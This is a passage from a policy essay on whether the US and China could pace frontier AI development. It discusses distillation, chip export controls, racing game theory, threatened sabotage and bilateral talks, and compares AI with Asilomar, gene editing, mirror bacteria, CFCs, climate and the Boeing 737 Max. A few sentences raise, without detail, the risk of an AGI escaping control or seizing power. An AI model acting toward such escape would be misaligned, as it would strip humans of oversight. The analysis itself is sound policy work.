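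IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American developers would lose by giving up computing power. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. If American developers gave up half of their computing power, their current lead would eventually shrink from 6.5 months to about three. If they gave up three-quarters, the lead would disappear, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.

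In the other slowdown, American companies would continue their research but test new models for longer before releasing them. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay about the same or even grow. But capabilities inside the American companies would advance as fast as before, so this would not be pacing. Longer testing would do more to prevent misuse by customers than loss of control inside a company.

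The evidence behind these estimates is limited. IFP checked its figure for distillation against a few experiments, including some by DeepSeek, and other researchers' estimates vary widely. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased American models would put the current gap at about nine months and the gap without distillation at 15 or 16 months.

American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. A Chinese grey market resells access to its models, and customers can still see many of the actions a model takes when it writes software. If the safeguards work, the American lead should grow. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

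A slowdown could also change what China does. The estimates largely assume that Chinese developers continue as they are, but Beijing might put more money into AI if it saw a chance to overtake. It might also pool its companies' computers. The Korea Times reports that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. That five-to-one gap is much smaller than the 16-fold gap between the two countries' leading companies.

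ChinaTalk makes a good case for a modest American slowdown but a much weaker one for a long pause. Some safety rules would hardly affect America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting the results costs very little compared with training them.

### Keeping chips from China

Export controls are the main reason the United States might be able to hold back alone. Anthropic supports them in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, which argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a large advantage in computing power partly because of these controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with cheaper Chinese models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

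The controls have changed several times. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The new limits in November also covered chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

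The main argument against the chip export controls is that China may learn to do without the restricted chips. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry and to find ways of using less computing power. If they succeed, the United States will no longer be able to slow China down, and inspectors will find it harder to count China's chips. The controls are therefore more useful for delaying China by a few years than for keeping a permanent lead.

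The controls could also affect whether China agrees to slow down. As long as they work, China has a reason to negotiate, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. But Chinese leaders may see little point in an agreement that leaves them permanently behind. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto.

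Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Falcucci, a reader of The Straits Times, replied in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study did not cover political leaders, who are used to negotiating with governments they insult. The export controls are probably a bigger obstacle to coordination than Amodei's language.

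### Racing and threatened sabotage

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing assume that developers can build AGI soon, that a country controlling it could dominate all the others, that national security depends on which country controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

Supporters can accept that AGI is dangerous and still want to race. They can argue that researchers need more capable models to learn how to make AI safe, so slowing down would delay safety research too. They can also point out that people would get new medicines and other benefits sooner.

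Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, provided the rival's choice is fixed.

The same payoffs can illustrate their objection that racing provokes the rival. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the country does. Racing then gives the country 2, while holding back gives it 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so holding back is better if that chance is above two-thirds. The exact fraction means little, because only the order of the payoffs matters to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. But the example shows that a country whose payoffs look like a prisoner's dilemma can still have a selfish reason to hold back, as long as its rival can see that it has done so.

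They also argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner. An AGI might escape control, someone might use it to seize power, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from building one. Rapid change might also bring down important institutions, or people might gradually hand control to AI systems. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. To use invented figures, if each of the five risks were independent and had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

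The danger of war is a particular problem for supporters of racing because it follows from their own assumptions. If the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it succeeded. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short essay, warns that governments may recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, so they may feel pressure to strike early. It recommends a shared international AI programme under joint oversight, so that no single country is ahead. Governments would then have to share their best technology with their rivals, which is much more than a limit on training would require.

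Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use the same fear to restrain both sides. If each country could disable the other's AI project, for example with a cyberattack on its data centres, neither could expect to win by racing, and they would not need a treaty. If sabotage leaves a cheat with 30 instead of 45.5 in the example of the secret project, the agreement holds when the chance of detection is above 17%, compared with 25% before.

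But sabotage makes mistakes more dangerous. A false alarm could lead a government to attack a country that had kept its word, and that country might hit back. Both sides would also need to know which projects would provoke an attack. Each would have a reason to spread out and hide its data centres, which would make inspection harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might help, but they put more hope in cooperation. Threatened sabotage seems most dangerous when each government has to guess where the other's limit is, so it seems most useful for enforcing limits that both have already agreed on.

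### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. At their White House meeting in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

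Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports that the September agreement also included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In the same speech, he discussed mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American farm products. Neither government has publicly made these deals depend on AI safety, but governments could later offer trade concessions like these to help secure an agreement on it.

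The latest result came from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua described the conversation more generally, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

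Bessent made clear that the agreement would not affect the race. The United States "must stay ahead", he said, because its own developers provided the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump announced some "joint guardrails" and repeated that whoever wins the race wins. Trump was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors, at least, could well think that pacing would do that.

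Amodei supports several levels of international agreement. He has welcomed the incident channel, and he wants the two countries to coordinate more closely on safety. He has also mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. A country could gain more by cheating on an agreement that limits the race more strictly.

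| Agreement | Status | What a cheat could gain | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about serious AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 | Less embarrassment | Some incidents become public anyway |
| Exchange testing practices | Expected | Very little | Try out the methods |
| Keep people involved in major military actions | Agreed in November 2026, according to Bessent | Faster weapons | Very difficult |
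| Allow training above a threshold only after audits | Proposed by Scholefield and colleagues | A lead in AI | Audits and checks on computing power |
| Halt more powerful training | Proposed by Scher and colleagues | Possibly a decisive lead | Chip tracking |

The military agreement is unusual because cheating could be valuable and would be hard to detect. The same drone might be able to attack with or without a person's approval, and an inspector could not tell by looking at it which way it would be used. The agreement may still affect how armed forces design and use their weapons, but neither side can rely on it heavily.

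The incident channel is easier to underestimate because it does not slow anyone down, and a government might dismiss a warning as a trick, just as a rival company might. But if both governments report accidents honestly for a few years, they will have more shared evidence about the danger and more reason to believe each other. They may also find some common ground quickly. GCSP lists four dangers that worry governments with very different political systems: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that people cannot control. Pacing would matter most for the fourth, which is also the most disputed.

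Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, urged the two governments to discuss pacing directly. The results they have announced since include no limit on the speed of development. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. This seems the more realistic request, because neither government would have to commit to slowing down. If they later decided to slow down, they would not have to spend the first year or two working out how to inspect each other.

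## What scientific agreement achieved with earlier technologies

Scientists warned about several earlier technologies before anyone knew how much harm the technologies would do. Some developers held back, while others carried on. In some cases the rivals were scientists competing for credit, and in others they were companies or countries with far more money at stake.

### Seven months without certain experiments

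In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist heard about the plan and rang Berg to object. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg decided to postpone that line of work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that in 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned frog genes in bacteria with two scientists from other laboratories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Berg found out only afterwards, and his own group lost its chance to be first.

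Researchers could now join DNA from almost any two organisms, and the result was known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could go ahead under strict safety rules.

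Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They gave up fairly little, because the pause covered only some experiments and the letter already proposed a conference to decide what to do next. Breaking the moratorium in secret would also have been pointless for most of them, because scientists have to publish a discovery to get credit for it. After Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the scientists' principles into detailed guidelines.

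The scientists also avoided the hardest ethical questions. Yi reports that David Baltimore, who opened the conference, ruled out discussing military uses or the genetic engineering of people. This made it easier to agree on rules for laboratory safety, but it left the participants without a shared view of what the technology was for.

Little commercial money was at stake in 1974, but more would be within a few years. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods that November, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and it soon received $100,000 from investors for work on cloning the insulin gene.

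Even this modest race put pressure on researchers to break the rules. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were trying to clone rat insulin genes used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results after discovering the mistake, though they later destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In this case, competition under a safety rule also produced a safer method. Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which could not carry unknown stretches of human or viral DNA.

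Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore probably did not prevent a disaster, but it is good evidence that competing scientists can stop together. Berg doubts the approach would work for today's controversies, partly because economic self-interest often plays a larger role in them.

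### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

Biologists tried something similar after the invention of CRISPR, a tool that makes it much easier to edit genes. *Trust in Science* compares their response to Asilomar because in both cases informal discussions led to a published call for restraint and then to a large conference. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

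In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls anyway, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none had stopped him. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a global moratorium on heritable editing, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

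The norm against editing babies failed to stop one determined person, though his punishment probably discouraged others. His experiment put three children at risk, but the harm could not spread quickly to everyone else. A norm that fails once in a decade may be tolerable for gene editing, but not for a technology with which one reckless developer could cause a global catastrophe, as in Polborn's model.

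Mirror bacteria might be such a technology. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and it would have few natural predators. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to attempts to create one and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they did not believe anyone was still pursuing mirror bacteria.

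The warning about mirror life has spread quickly, even though the danger does not exist yet. *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (ECOticias, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization explained in February 2026 why mirror life could be catastrophic. It also reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, and that two funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to make mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, then regulating key technologies.

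Scientists find it harder to agree about research that might lead to mirror bacteria. Mirror proteins may make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body, but work on them also brings a mirror cell closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists two articles that *Nature* published in the same week on how far to restrict this research. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board said the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. So far, the scientists who gave up mirror bacteria have lost only a distant goal, not an existing product, and restraint will be harder to maintain if someone gets close to making them.

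### Why DuPont came to support a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. There they would break down and release chlorine, and a single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

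DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company went from defending CFCs to supporting international limits on them. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", while urging Congress to wait two or three years for better science. Like an AI company with a safety framework, DuPont made a conditional promise and could judge for itself whether the condition was met.

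American consumers and regulators acted early. Companies began removing CFCs from their spray cans, and the US government then banned most such uses. European governments did not ban them, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market to foreign rivals. AI companies fear a similar loss if they slow down alone.

In the early 1980s new reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had already patented a way to make HFC-134a, which later became the leading alternative, in 1980. But customers had no reason to pay more for a new chemical while CFCs were cheap and legal.

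In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The next year DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and its managers expected strict American regulation. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also saw a chance to make money. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, a company could sell 80% less and earn the same revenue, and it would have fewer competitors. DuPont could benefit in this way only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. The science still mattered, because without it governments and customers would have had no reason to give up a cheap and useful product.

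In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty so that producers could not simply move their factories there, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In March 1988, an international panel confirmed ozone losses over North America, Europe and Asia, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. Governments later set up a fund to help poorer countries. Such benefits made it cheaper and easier for countries to meet their targets, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. By 2009 every country had joined.

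Scientists can also catch cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they noticed that the level of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions then dropped again.

### Climate change and the cost of restraint

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, wanted to organise climate science in much the same way. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he recalls that in 1987 he recommended a formal international body to assess it. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the following year. In 2021 the panel concluded that human activity has unequivocally warmed the planet, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

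Capital Chemist, a chemists' newsletter, points out that the CFC industry was much smaller and narrower than the industries behind climate change. DuPont could replace one product with another, but an oil company could lose most of its business. Whole economies also depend on fossil fuels, so governments have been reluctant to make them expensive.

Another explanation, from ADST, which publishes American diplomats' oral histories, is that the ozone negotiators involved industry, while climate talks included only governments and had less support from China and the United States. But involving industry helped with ozone largely because some companies expected to gain from the treaty. Oil companies might have used a role in the climate talks to weaken any agreement.

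Climate change shows that competitors may be unwilling to make expensive sacrifices even when scientific agreement is strong and the harm is visible. Countries have moved faster where a substitute became cheap, as with solar power. Even the Montreal Protocol worked more slowly for methyl bromide, a pesticide that some American strawberry growers kept using under exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline.

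### A regulator that relied on Boeing

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Asilomar with the AI race: "Scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely hold back." Its example is the 737 Max, an airliner that Boeing developed under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and did not mention the software in the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

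Nobody in aviation disputed that crashes were bad or that aircraft needed testing, and Boeing had much to lose from an accident. Yet it hid a danger in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, the disclosure of which would have made the plane slower and more expensive to introduce. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the regulator about the software.

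This is a useful warning about Amodei's proposal to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Embedded evaluators would work for an outside organisation, which should make them more independent than Boeing's certifiers were. But they would need access to whatever a company most wants to hide, and Anthropic did not give METR full access in October.

### Where AI fits

The cases differ in how much actors gave up by holding back, how many had to do so, whether others could detect cheating, whether a safer substitute existed, and whether harm had already appeared.

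| Case | Cost of restraint | Actors | Could others see cheating? | Safer substitute | Had harm appeared? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some months of research | Many laboratories, mostly on public money | Usually, once scientists published | Other experiments, and later artificial genes | No | Seven-month pause, then safety rules |
| CFCs | Moderate | A few large producers | Yes, through production records and air samples | Yes, at a higher price | There were signs, but proof came after the treaty | Almost complete phase-out |
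| Climate change | Very high | Every country | Largely | Increasingly | Yes | Emissions kept rising |
| Heritable gene editing | Low | Many laboratories and clinics | Not reliably before a birth | Embryo testing, for most inherited diseases | No | One researcher broke the norm |
| Mirror bacteria | Low so far | Few laboratories | Unclear | Mirror molecules without living cells | No | No known attempt since the warning |

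AI looks most like climate change in how much restraint would cost the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, whereas CFCs were one of DuPont's many products. But pacing AI development would cost much less than banning it, and Anthropic's six-week delay did little visible damage. The cost to each company would also fall if a law slowed all of them, as DuPont had less to fear from a limit that also covered its European rivals.

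AI is closer to the CFC case in the number of actors involved. A handful of American companies lead, and the United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). An agreement among a few companies could therefore cover most frontier AI development today. It would cover less if dozens of Chinese developers caught up, or if anyone could build dangerous systems from models that are free to download.

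People disagree about how easily a developer could cheat. Inspectors might be able to count chips, but they can't detect a secret training run by sampling the air, as they can with some nuclear tests. A company can also profit from a hidden advance by using it to build its next model, whereas a biologist in 1974 had to publish to get credit for a discovery. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside inspection of its models' weights and training, which would leave chip counts as the main evidence.

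Whether AI has a safer substitute depends on what people want from it. Existing models and specialised systems could provide many of the benefits in medicine and science, but they would not satisfy a company or government that wants to be first to automate AI research.

A company that is good at safety might still gain from strict rules, much as DuPont did. Maxwell and Briscoe call an alliance between environmentalists and profit-seekers a coalition of "the green and the greedy". DuPont's self-interest did not make the ozone treaty a bad one, so critics who accuse Anthropic of seeking favourable regulation may be right about its motives, but the regulation could still be good. The more serious difference is that chemists could check that HFC-134a contains no chlorine, while no test can yet establish that an advanced AI system is safe.

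AI has already caused some harm, but the catastrophe that experts fear has not happened. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may turn out to resemble the ozone hole, which was visible and alarming while scientists still disputed its wider meaning. Someone who doubts that language models could ever escape human control would see the attack as an ordinary security failure.

### Whether governments need a crisis first

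Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a crisis. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, governments agreed on conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they created the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. In both cases, experts had understood the risk long before governments acted.

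Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a crisis does not by itself make governments cooperate. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people according to official figures, and governments still mostly acted separately. According to the report, a response works best when institutions already exist, people accept their authority and the main countries have similar interests. The banking crisis met these conditions fairly well because it hit all the major economies at once.

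The report's third case, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, is weaker evidence. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues say it helped clarify which targets are off limits to states, but they also note that a United Nations group had developed norms for cyberspace as early as 2015. The attack seems to have strengthened rules that already existed. All three cases the report studies closely are crises, so they cannot show how often foresight succeeds without one.

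The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample. Benedick calls it preventive action, because governments accepted immediate costs to avoid a danger that was still theoretical. When they signed, measurements had not shown a clear loss of ozone outside Antarctica, and most scientists considered the hole there an anomaly. But Maxwell and Briscoe describe the hole as a political trigger, since a frightening image got much more attention than a gradual decline would have. Both accounts can be true, since governments acted without waiting for a disaster but may still have needed a shock.

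Asilomar needed neither, although its rules bound scientists through their funding and the NIH began relaxing those rules in 1978. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force in March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty also dealt with a danger in advance and has lasted half a century, but the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. The claim about crises therefore holds up better for rules that are both burdensome and enforceable than for international rules in general.

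Waiting for a crisis is especially risky when the warning may come late. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled with no visible effect on ozone, then crossed an unexpected threshold, and ozone collapsed. American and Japanese satellites missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the predictions. AI may not behave like the atmosphere, but developers could also miss a dangerous ability that appears suddenly or that their tests were not designed to find.

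An AI accident might also fail to unite governments, because if it hurt only one country, a rival might see a chance to get ahead. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and setting up emergency contacts and ways to shut models down. Governments had done some of this for ozone. They signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the British scientists published their discovery. It put no limits on CFCs, but it gave negotiators a framework for adding them later in Montreal.
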